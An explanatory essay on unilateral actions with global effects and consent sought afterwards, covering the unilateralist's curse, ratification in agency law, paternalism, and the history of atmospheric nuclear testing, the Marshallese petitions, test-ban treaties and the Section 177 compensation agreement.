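# Unilateral actions with global effects, and how consent was sought afterwards

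## What consent after the fact means

Consent after the fact is agreement that people give, or that others say they gave, once an action has begun or ended. In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and fallout drifted across the Pacific onto people who had no part in the decision. In 1983 the American and Marshallese governments signed an agreement that provided compensation and settled the islanders' legal claims. Signing it could be seen as accepting the test or only as ending the legal dispute. The same question comes up with geoengineering experiments, satellites, internet protocols, research on dangerous viruses and, more recently, advanced AI systems.

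A *unilateral action* is one that a single actor or small group takes without the agreement of the others it affects. A *global externality* is a cost, risk or benefit that an action creates for people worldwide who had no part in the decision. Nuclear fallout is a cost, a free navigation signal is mostly a benefit, and a laboratory-made virus is a risk that may never cause harm.

The economist Martin Weitzman used the term *free driver* for an actor who can impose an effect on everyone so cheaply that it needs nobody else's help. Too much gets done, because whoever wants the most of the effect sets the level for the whole world. This reverses economists' more usual concern, the free rider, who enjoys a benefit that others pay for. Too little gets done in that case because everyone hopes someone else will pay, and the standard example is cutting carbon emissions.

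### The unilateralist's curse

A free driver need not be selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty nations that could each cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen think this is a bad idea, but one thinks it is a good idea and goes ahead. Even if all twenty care only about the common good, the group will act too often, because the nation with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value decides for everyone. The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value wins and overpays.

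Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so that it does net harm. Each actor estimates its value with a normally distributed random error, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. An actor therefore goes ahead by mistake only if its error exceeds +1, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. The chance that at least one of *N* independent actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is 58% for five actors, 82% for ten and 97% for twenty. The estimates are unbiased, so half of them are too low, but these don't offset the ones that are too high, because an actor who declines cannot stop another from proceeding.

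The 82% figure depends heavily on the laboratories being independent. Laboratories that read the same papers and run the same simulations tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may behave more like three or four independent actors, and 82% would then be too high. Self-interest has the opposite effect, because an actor who keeps the profit and spreads the harm will go ahead even on an estimate that is bad for the world.

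Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's excess. They can do this by pooling evidence or by raising their own threshold for acting. In a version of the model where the true value is random, with mean 0 and variance 1, each actor should wait for an estimate above 0.54 if there are two actors, and above 1 if there are four. The most practical way is deference, which means following existing law or holding a majority vote and abiding by it, a policy they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their historical example is a *moratorium*, a temporary halt, voluntary or imposed, while rules are decided. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research, and the halt held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines.

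The simplest version of the vote includes only those able to carry out the action. Bostrom and colleagues point out that two of three capable actors may favour a project that almost all of the millions it affects oppose. Some outsiders may also be unable to act precisely because they thought the project was a bad idea and never developed the capability. The paper leaves open whom actors should defer to. That question is central for global externalities, since a fair vote among the nuclear powers could have solved the statistical problem and still left out most of the people under the fallout.

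The main objection to the principle of conformity is historical. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their peers would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought that leaking was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and answer that people remember unilateral successes better than failures, that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg, and that the curse can be real even if past ages suffered more from too much obedience. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, interprets this as a concession that the historical record does not support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues concede only that a net benefit from conformity is "not at all clear". But their answer about a wider electorate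 does weaken the principle, because deferring to the group gives little guidance at the moment of decision if one may redraw the group until the verdict looks right.

### Prior, tacit, hypothetical and later consent

*Prior consent* is agreement to an action before it happens, given by the people it affects or by someone entitled to speak for them. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the example of Odysseus, who orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he commands once he hears the Sirens. The crew may hold him there against his protests because he told them to beforehand.

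Tacit consent is consent by silence or conduct. If a chairman announces a new meeting time, asks for objections and hears none, the board has agreed to it. The philosopher A. John Simmons used a case like this in the 1970s to work out when silence counts as consent. People must know that their consent is at issue, and they must have a reasonable period in which to object and know when it ends. Objecting must be fairly easy, and its consequences must not be severe. Simmons concluded that people do not consent to a government merely by continuing to live under it. Global externalities are even harder to fit to these conditions, because nobody can leave the atmosphere.

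Hypothetical consent is a claim about what people would accept if they were rational and well informed, and it doesn't require anyone to actually agree. Dworkin relies on it to defend some protective laws, which he likens to insurance that sensible people would take out against their own lapses. He also admits that an argument over what rational people would accept may really be a moral disagreement. The same problem arises when a government or company says humanity would surely have agreed to its project.

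*After-the-fact consent* takes several forms. *Ratification*, in law, means approving an earlier act done without authority, so that it counts as authorised from the start. *Acquiescence* is a lack of protest that others later treat as acceptance. *Adoption by use* is the claim that people accepted something by choosing to use it. A *release of claims* is a settlement term in which the harmed party gives up the right to sue, usually in return for money. Ratification has well-developed rules on when later approval is genuine, which are useful for checking the other three.

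### What valid ratification needs

Ratification is a concept in agency law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, describes an agent as someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. Sections 4.01 to 4.07 cover ratification. If an agent signs a contract without authority and the principal later affirms it, the contract binds the principal as if the agent had been authorized when signing.

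Because ratification applies retroactively, its conditions are strict. The law professor Deborah DeMott, who had been the Restatement's Reporter (its lead drafter), explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and must approve a specific act, so open-ended approval does not count. The knowledge requirement has an exception for wilful ignorance. In an example from the Restatement's commentary, a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building, and approves the agent's purchase without inspecting it, bears the risk of expensive rewiring.

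Keeping a benefit does not always show approval either. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), a principal received property that an agent had bought without authority, and sold it before learning the facts. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that this was not ratification, because the principal could no longer return the property when the facts came out. Claims that people accepted a system by using it often involve a similar situation, in which people learn what the system does only after they can no longer go back to life without it.

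The analogy is also limited because an act can be ratified only if the person who did it was acting, or claimed to be acting, on the principal's behalf. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (Ninth Circuit, 2018), a man who had received an illegal advertising text sued three payday lenders and two marketing firms, arguing that they had ratified the message by accepting the business that such texts brought in. The court rejected the claim against four of the five because the sender had never acted for them or heard of them. The claim against the fifth, which had hired the sender, failed because the firm did not know that the texts were unlawful and had seen nothing that would make a reasonable firm investigate.

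A state that tests a bomb for its own defence does not act on behalf of the islanders downwind, so strictly they have nothing to ratify. They can forgive the test, settle, or stop complaining, but they cannot make it an act done in their name. A state or company that claims to act for all humanity comes closer to being an agent in the legal sense, and that role carries obligations. An agent who wants the principal's consent to what would otherwise be a breach of duty must act in good faith and disclose every material fact that it knows or should know.

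The remaining sections require the principal to be legally able to ratify, to do so before ratification becomes unfair to third parties, and to accept the whole transaction or none of it. Under Section 4.02, a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss does not excuse the agent by doing so. In the Restatement's illustration, an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt. The principal may file a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what is left and still sue the agent.

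Accepting compensation may mean very little. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled an injured client's case without permission and stole the $25,000. The client recovered the same sum from a state fund that protects clients, and the insurer argued that taking this money ratified the settlement. The Colorado appeals court ruled that it did not clearly do so, because nothing the client signed mentioned that effect. A release of claims is different because the signer expressly gives up the right to sue, but signing one does not by itself show approval of the original act.

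National rules differ on whether silence counts as consent. DeMott writes that a principal who knows everything and merely stays silent has not agreed, although past dealings or a retained benefit can change that. In Belgium, a long silence can count as implied ratification. In Germany the other party may demand an answer, and two weeks without a reply count as refusal. In South Africa a court will find ratification only if no other reading of the principal's conduct is reasonable. The choice of default rule largely determines what acquiescence proves, and in international disputes the party that benefits from silence often proposes how to interpret it.

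### Approval that the action itself produced

Informed approval can still be suspect if the action brought it about. Dworkin introduced "future-oriented consent" for parents, who restrict a child now and bet that the child will later see the wisdom of it. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended the idea to adults and based the justification for coercing people for their own good on their actual consent. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes her as saying that the consent may come before or after the interference, and that the person need only be disposed to consent when asked or on learning a relevant fact. But a successful brainwasher always gets explicit consent, and Van De Veer's reply to Carter includes a brainwashing example.

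Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) answers this objection by arguing that prior consent obtained by brainwashing is worthless too, so the problem is how the approval came about, not when. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas someone whom a passer-by pulls off an unsafe bridge can think it over and decide whether to approve. Upbringing is a harder case because children raised in a cult, or in an ordinary home, never held an earlier opinion for their parents to override. Chwang leaves open how to tell good causes of approval from bad ones. People who grow up with a technology are in much the same position as these children. Their approval may be sincere and well reasoned, but the technology had already shaped the world in which they formed it.

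Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, not knowing that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner may be glad and still want payment for the bag. For Chwang, consent means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, so people can welcome GPS or the internet without having consented to how either began.

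Van De Veer objected that a person may die before giving the expected approval, which would make the rightness of the act depend on luck. Chwang replied that if the actual facts decide whether an act was right, luck can undermine prior consent too, as when someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed. If reasonable expectations decide, luck undermines neither kind of consent. This reply works for chance deaths, such as a lightning strike, but much less well when the action itself may kill people, because it then prevents those with the most reason to object from doing so.

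These arguments all concern someone who interferes for the other person's own good. A state that tests weapons or a company that launches a product acts largely for its own ends, so it has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt. Even a well-meaning rescuer must stop when told to. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, if a man pulled off an unsafe bridge condemns the rescue, his objection makes any further interference wrong, though not the rescue itself.

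### Legitimacy and the four questions

Someone has *legitimacy* in the moral sense if they have the right to decide for others, and in the factual sense if people widely accept that they have that right. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish these senses in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). A survey can measure acceptance but cannot show that it is deserved.

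Another distinction, from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, is between legitimacy based on procedure, where people had a part in the decision, and legitimacy based on results, where the decision served them well. Appeals to consent after the fact rely heavily on results. The unilateralist's curse is a reason for caution, because if ten actors each take a bad gamble, a few will probably come out ahead and be able to cite good results. Buchanan and Keohane argue that bodies such as the World Trade Organization need both kinds of legitimacy. Such a body must meet minimal moral standards and do better than the feasible alternatives, and it must also keep the consent of democratic states and stay open to challenge from outside.

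Four questions follow, and they apply to every case, whether the claimed consent is a treaty, a payment, a silence or a billion users.

1. Did those affected know the facts? The date on which the material information came out matters as much as the date of the signature.
2. Could they refuse? A refusal has to be possible at a bearable cost, and it has to make some difference to what happens next.
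3. Who spoke for them? It may have been a government, a court, a scientific body or nobody, and a spokesman needs authority from the people concerned.
4. Did they gain a lasting say? Money can settle a past harm, while a vote or a veto over the next action changes who decides.

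## Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests and the 1963 test ban

Between 1945 and 1980 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China exploded nuclear weapons in the open air with a combined yield of about 440 megatons of TNT. No government asked the rest of the world first, although the United States did once formally ask the people who lived on a test site. On 10 February 1946, after a Sunday church service, Commodore Ben Wyatt asked the people of Bikini whether they would give up their atoll "for the welfare of all men". Their leader, Juda, replied that everything was in God's hands, and the islanders left. Washington had chosen the site the month before, according to *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025). The islanders also felt indebted to the Americans for ending a brutal Japanese occupation, and many expected to return soon.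 Their consent was therefore only a formality, because a refusal would have changed nothing and they did not know that they were leaving for good.

In 1947 the UN Security Council, at American request, made the United States trustee of the Marshall Islands, with a duty to protect the inhabitants' health and land. This duty made it closer to an agent of the islanders than a state testing only for its own defence would be. In April 1948, after only three tests, Rear Admiral Parsons reported that the islands "in the main" did not meet the weather requirements for a test site, which included winds that would keep fallout away from people. The United States kept testing there until August 1958. Its 67 tests in the islands, including the first three, had a total yield of 108.5 megatons.

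### Castle Bravo

The largest of these tests was Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split it and produced extra tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels fusion. The bomb stood on the surface of the reef, so the explosion drew up pulverised coral, which became radioactive and fell back as a fine white dust.

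Some of the fallout landed on Rongelap, about 110 miles to the east, where children played with the dust as if it were snow. On Rongerik, further east, a radiation meter at an American military post went off its scale within half a day. The military evacuated its own men about a day before it collected the people of Rongelap. They waited more than two days and received near-lethal doses. Utrik, about 300 miles from Bikini, also received heavy fallout. Brookhaven National Laboratory put the average adult thyroid dose there at about 1,550 milligray, while the consultants Sanford Cohen & Associates estimated 27,000, partly because they counted the passing cloud and the dust on people's skin. Even the lower figure is several times the average for residents evacuated from the town beside Chernobyl.

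American officials described the exposure as an accident caused by a change in the wind, which the record supports only in part. The explosion was larger than expected, but at the midnight briefing before the test, forecasters had reported that winds at 20,000 feet were heading for Rongelap. The commanders judged them too slow to matter and went ahead. In 1946 the Navy had moved the Rongelap people away before tests several hundred times smaller. After the first atomic test, in New Mexico, the army's radiation safety chief had recommended that similar tests take place at least 150 miles from any population, and Bravo was about 700 times as powerful as the New Mexico bomb.

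The fallout also reached the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23 fishing outside the declared danger zone. On 11 March 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that a "routine atomic test" had unexpectedly exposed some islanders and American staff to radiation, and that none had burns and all were well. Three days later the boat reached its home port with a sick crew, and the Japanese press published the story. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese inspectors found contaminated fish on 683 boats that year and 457 tons of tuna above the legal limit. By the summer of 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

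### The Marshallese petition

On 20 April 1954, the Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests at once (U.S. Mission to the United Nations, *Petition from the Marshallese People*, 1954). Eleven members of a standing committee of their congress and 100 other citizens signed, explaining that collecting more signatures by ship would take three months. They praised the American administration as the most agreeable they could remember. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the good of all the world's people and could not take place elsewhere, they asked for evacuation beforehand, safety training, and adequate payment for lost land and houses. They pointed out that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much of the danger if someone had told them not to drink the water.

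The United States exploded three more bombs at Bikini and Enewetak in the next 24 days, with a combined yield of about 22 megatons. The U.S. Department of State drafted the reply, *Marshallese Petition* (1954), with the approval of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Departments of Defense and the Interior. The reply expressed great regret and called the safety suggestions "eminently reasonable", but it did not promise to stop the tests. Officials wrote that, "as the petitioners rightly imply", the country would not be testing unless careful study had shown this to be necessary for general peace and security. The petitioners had only described what they would want if somebody decided the tests were necessary. The officials treated this fallback request as an admission that the tests were justified, which is a risk for anyone who objects to an action and also bargains over its terms.

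The reply also contained an incorrect assurance that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' health. In 2004 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that the tests would cause about 500 extra cancers among the roughly 14,000 people who had lived in the islands in the 1950s. A government-sponsored paper lowered the estimate to 170 in 2010.

The petition went to the Trusteeship Council, a UN body on which the United States had a vote. Washington preferred to keep it there, and in May Murphy, the Acting Secretary of State, instructed the American mission to avoid any special notice to the Security Council. According to Gerig's State Department record, *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, India proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether testing in a trust territory was legal. India and Syria voted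 for this, seven members including the United States voted against, and three abstained. The Council then adopted a text by Belgium, France and Britain by nine votes to three, as resolution 1082, *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954). The resolution left the decision on further tests to the United States and asked for precautions.

The islanders petitioned again in March 1956, when the administration announced a new series of tests. The Marshallese Congress Hold-Over Committee's *Re-iteration of the Marshallese People's Petition to the United Nations* (1956) repeated the demand for an immediate halt. American officials drafted a reply, the *Draft Statement on Nuclear Tests in US Trust Territory*, stating that a halt was "not yet possible" and that President Eisenhower had made the decision himself. The Marshallese had a recognised body to speak for them, a formal channel for objecting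 and, by 1954, experience of what the tests did, but they had no power to refuse them.

### How the facts became public

People far from the test sites needed scientists to tell them they were affected. Large explosions lift radioactive particles into the stratosphere, and these come down over months or years across whole hemispheres. Measurements after the 1954 tests showed hot spots from Sri Lanka to Mexico City. The governments that ran the tests held most of the fallout data.

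In December 1955 the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) to collect and assess measurements from member states. The United States and Britain supported it partly as an alternative to the immediate halt to testing that India and others wanted, but the committee gave governments without nuclear weapons a common set of figures. Scientists still use its dose estimates to calculate how many people the fallout harmed.

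At the end of 1958, a group of citizens and scientists in St Louis began their own survey of strontium-90 in children's milk teeth. Strontium-90, a product of nuclear fission, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and settles in growing bones and teeth. A milk tooth lost at six or seven therefore shows the level of fallout around the time of birth. Families posted in about 300,000 teeth over the following decade. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising steeply in children born in the early 1950s, as hydrogen bomb tests began. Parents now had evidence of the tests' effect on their own children that did not come from the Atomic Energy Commission.

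The American chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition among scientists for a test ban. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave it to the United Nations with more than 9,000 signatures, a number that later passed 11,000. In 1960 a US Senate subcommittee ordered him to name the people who had helped to collect the signatures, and he refused.

Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, answered the protests by persuading Eisenhower that more testing would produce "virtually clean weapons", almost pure fusion bombs with no worldwide fallout. The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii found a flaw in this argument in 1957. Fusion releases many neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive isotope with a half-life of about 5,700 years. His article led Andrei Sakharov, a colleague in the Soviet weapons programme, to calculate how many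 people the carbon-14 would harm.

### How many people the tests will harm

Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions in the Atmosphere*, reconstructs Sakharov's calculation. Sakharov took the tests up to 1958 as 50 megatons and estimated how much carbon-14 their neutrons had made and how much of it would enter human bodies. He assumed that the world's population would settle at 30 billion, and that each sievert of radiation dose, spread over any number of people, would cause 0.06 serious illnesses. These included cancers, hereditary diseases and damage to the immune system. His result was about 40 victims a year at first, with the number falling as the carbon-14 decayed. The total follows from the average lifetime of a carbon-14 atom, which is its half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 8,200 years:

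40 victims a year × 8,200 years ≈ 330,000 victims

That is about 6,600 people per megaton. A few months later, Pauling published a similar estimate in *Science*, that 30 megatons would cause 55,000 children to be born with serious defects, as well as many more stillbirths and early deaths.

Several of Sakharov's inputs were wrong, but the errors partly cancel. The true total yield by the end of 1957 was already about 95 megatons. He assumed about 50% more carbon-14 per megaton than UNSCEAR later did, and a future population of 30 billion rather than UNSCEAR's 10 billion. But he put the risk of cancer at only 1 to 2% per sievert, whereas the US National Academies estimated 5 to 20% in 2006. Scaled up to the full 440 megatons, his figure becomes about 3 million. Von Hippel's own calculation, which uses UNSCEAR's dose of 26 million person-sieverts (the sum of everyone's doses) and the Academies'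 risk range, gives 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses. Neither calculation allows for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which dilutes carbon-14 and lowers the dose.

In January 2026, the humanitarian organisation Norwegian People's Aid published a similar figure in *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*, where the public health physician Tilman Ruff estimated at least two million extra cancer deaths over time and a similar number from heart attacks and strokes. The announcement doesn't include a calculation, but the usual method gives a cancer figure of this size. UNSCEAR estimates a collective dose of about 30 million person-sieverts from all types of fallout. With a cancer risk of 5 to 20% per sievert, and roughly 50% of those cancers fatal, that dose would cause between 750,000 and 3 million deaths. Campaigners often quote a much lower figure of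 430,000 deaths, from a 1991 study by Makhijani's institute and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which counts only doses received up to 2000. The difference is mostly due to carbon-14, because people will receive 90% of the carbon-14 dose after 2050.

All these totals depend on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. Dividing 26 million person-sieverts among 10 billion people over 8,200 years gives each person about 0.3 microsieverts a year, compared with roughly 2,400 from natural sources. The Academies judged that the linear model fits the evidence best, and a large 2023 study of nuclear workers found that cancer deaths rose with dose at fairly low levels. But those workers received far higher doses than anyone will ever get from carbon-14. Critics of the model think cells may completely repair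 such slight damage, and UNSCEAR itself advised in 2012 against multiplying very low doses by very large populations to predict deaths. The estimate for heart disease and stroke is even weaker, because the International Commission on Radiological Protection assumes that doses below about 0.5 gray do not affect circulation, and most people received hundreds of times less than that from fallout.

I would treat two million as the standard model's estimate, with a real possibility that the true number is much smaller. The people of Rongelap and Utrik received large doses, so the harm to them doesn't depend on this dispute.

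Von Hippel adds that nobody will be able to distinguish the global victims from the far larger number of people who get the same diseases for other reasons. Most of the victims have not been born. They cannot protest, settle or forgive, so someone else has to give any later consent for them.

### The moratorium and the 1963 treaty

The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. The moratorium rested on separate announcements, which each government could withdraw. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed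 within weeks.

The two countries carried out 176 tests in 1961 and 1962, with a combined yield of 264 megatons. That is 60% of the yield of all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere to date. The total includes a 50-megaton Soviet bomb, the largest ever detonated. Sakharov had told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that some of these tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

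Negotiators had been stuck on verification. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from thousands of miles away, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the problem. Sakharov urged his government to take this approach, and von Hippel credits him with some influence, although President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already publicly offered an atmospheric ban in September 1961.

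The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. More than 100 states signed within a few months.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to protest. Hall (2026), writing for the physicians' organisation in *30 years later*, credits protests over health and the environment. Von Hippel also gives weight to the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments in October 1962. The treaty's terms suggest that protest did more to decide which tests were banned than how far weapons programmes were restricted. The treaty ended the fallout that people could measure in milk and teeth but allowed testing to continue underground. By then the three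 signatories had released 409 megatons and learned most of what they wanted from atmospheric tests, so they gave up relatively little.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its parties, but it contains no admission of fault and no provision for victims of earlier tests. Governments took up victims' claims separately and much later. Roughly three quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, most of them after 1963. France and China never joined the treaty, and their tests added another 31 megatons to the atmosphere before France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980.

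The treaty gave other countries only a limited say. Any party may propose an amendment, but adopting it requires a majority that includes all three original signatories. A group of non-nuclear states used this procedure to call a conference in 1991 on their proposal to extend the ban to underground tests. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and either could have blocked it alone.

### Australia and New Zealand against France

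France moved its tests from Algeria to Polynesia in 1966, and fallout drifted over the South Pacific. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand brought separate cases against France at the International Court of Justice. Australia argued, among other things, that depositing fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty and its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. The Australian government had used that right in the 1950s to let Britain test bombs on Australian soil, without asking the Aboriginal people who lived nearby.

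France refused to appear. It replied by letter that the Court had no jurisdiction, because France had excluded national defence when it accepted the Court's authority. On 22 June 1973 the judges voted eight to six for an interim order that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while the cases continued. France carried out its tests that summer and again in 1974. At the time, lawyers disagreed about whether such orders were binding, and the Court first ruled that they were in 2001. New Zealand sent a frigate to the edge of the test zone with a cabinet minister on board.

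France then changed its position without conceding anything to the Court. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that the weapons programme was advanced enough for France to start testing underground after that summer's tests. President Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers repeated this at press conferences, on television and at the United Nations. France carried out its last atmospheric test that September.

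On 20 December 1974 the Court ruled, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France in law. Its reasoning, which international lawyers still rely on, has four steps:

1. A state can create a legal obligation for itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound.
2. The declaration needs no reply or acceptance from other states, and nothing in return.
3. It binds for the same reason that treaties do, which is that states must be able to trust each other's word.
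4. France had addressed its statements to the whole world, and they could not be read as leaving it an "arbitrary power of reconsideration".

The judges then found that the real aim of Australia and New Zealand was to stop the tests. Since France now had to stop testing, there was no dispute left to decide. The Court never ruled on whether it had jurisdiction or whether atmospheric testing was unlawful.

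The dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked for a declaration that the tests were illegal, and that the majority had rewritten its claim without hearing Australia on the point. I think they were right. A declaration would have covered the tests already carried out and helped anyone who later sought redress, and it might also have counted against China. Australia and New Zealand got most of what they wanted in practice, but the Court accepted France's promise on their behalf.

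France's promise did not cover underground tests. The 1974 judgments allowed the applicants to return to the Court if France broke its word. In 1995 President Chirac announced new underground tests at the same atolls, and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The judges refused by twelve votes to three because the earlier judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. France finished the series in January 1996 and signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions that September.

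### The test ban since October 2025

That treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, extends the 1963 rule to every environment and to explosions of any size. The five main nuclear powers understand it to prohibit any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. The General Assembly approved it by 158 votes to 3. It now has 188 signatories, and the newspaper Kommersant, in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), counted 179 ratifications. It still cannot enter into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The large nuclear powers have observed voluntary moratoriums since the 1990s, and North Korea carried out the last confirmed test in 2017.

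On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy tests warheads, and that some listeners thought he meant missile tests. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, warned that if the United States resumed full nuclear explosions, other countries would too, and would use the chance to catch up. The United States has far more test data than any other country and would lose some of that advantage.

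Early in 2026 Washington accused China of a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a yield of about 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb. It also repeated an older charge against Russia. Both countries deny testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In October the director of the Arms Control Association told diplomats that independent seismologists and the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) could not determine what caused the 2020 event (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). On-site inspections might settle the matter, but the treaty does not permit them until it enters into force. Very small tests in large underground cavities are especially hard to detect, because the cavity muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick,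 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives that aims to make such tests easier to detect.

The US Mission to the United Nations went beyond accusing China and, in announcing an event on 8 October 2026, called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Yet in May the United States, Britain and France had proposed that the five powers discuss better ways of detecting small tests. The five met in New York in the week of 5 October and published nothing about the outcome.

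The norm still holds in practice. In another speech in September, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director said the administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test in 2026, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. Russia's foreign ministry told the state broadcaster RT in *Захарова* (2026) that Russia was observing its moratorium and regarded Trump's order as a direct threat to it. In November a Russian envoy said that tests might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond, according to Москва 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

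None of the governments involved has proposed resuming atmospheric tests. The United States and Russia remain bound by the 1963 treaty, so an American or Russian test would have to be underground and keep its debris inside the country's borders. Either country could leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

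## Compensation for people harmed by nuclear tests

The first government payment for fallout came in January 1955, less than a year after the Bravo test, when the United States gave Japan $2 million for the harm to the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew and to the fishing industry. American officials described the money as *ex gratia*, a voluntary payment that admits no legal liability, and Japan accepted it as full settlement of its claims. Most later schemes similarly require people to give up the right to sue in return for money. The United States set up schemes for the Marshall Islands and for its own citizens, and France set up one for Polynesia and Algeria.

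### The Section 177 Agreement

In the early 1980s about 5,000 Marshall Islanders, in fourteen groups, were suing the United States in an American court while their government negotiated an end to the American trusteeship. The negotiations produced the Compact of Free Association, which gave the islands self-government and American aid but let the United States keep control of their defence and a missile range at Kwajalein Atoll. In Section 177 of the Compact, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating islanders for damage from the tests. *Implementation of Section 177 of the Compact of Free Association*, which the two governments signed in Majuro on 25 June 1983, set out the terms. It took effect with the Compact in October 1986.

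Article I required the United States to pay $150 million into a fund. An American investment firm would manage the money and aim to earn at least $18 million a year, so that the fund could last for ever. Article II fixed the payments for the first 15 years:

| Purpose | Total, $ million |
| --- | --- |
| People of Bikini | 75 |
| People of Enewetak | 48.75 |
| Awards by the claims tribunal | 45.75 |
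| People of Rongelap | 37.5 |
| Health care | 30 |
| People of Utrik | 22.5 |
| Running the tribunal | 7.5 |
| Medical and radiation monitoring | 3 |
| Total | 270 |

Articles III to V cover administration. Local councils distribute the four atolls' money, and a Nuclear Claims Tribunal, independent of the Marshallese government, decides all claims arising from the tests. The tribunal has no power over the United States. The payments are mostly tax-free.

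The next three articles transferred risks to the islands. Under Article VI the people of Bikini received the warships sunk in their lagoon, with oil and live ammunition still in the hulls, and the Marshallese government took on any liability for them. The United States also repeated its promise to pay for resettling Bikini, "at a time which cannot now be determined". Article VII made the Marshallese government responsible for controlling the use of contaminated land. In Article VIII the United States recorded its conclusion that its radiological survey of the northern islands was its best effort and could help to estimate the health risks of living there.

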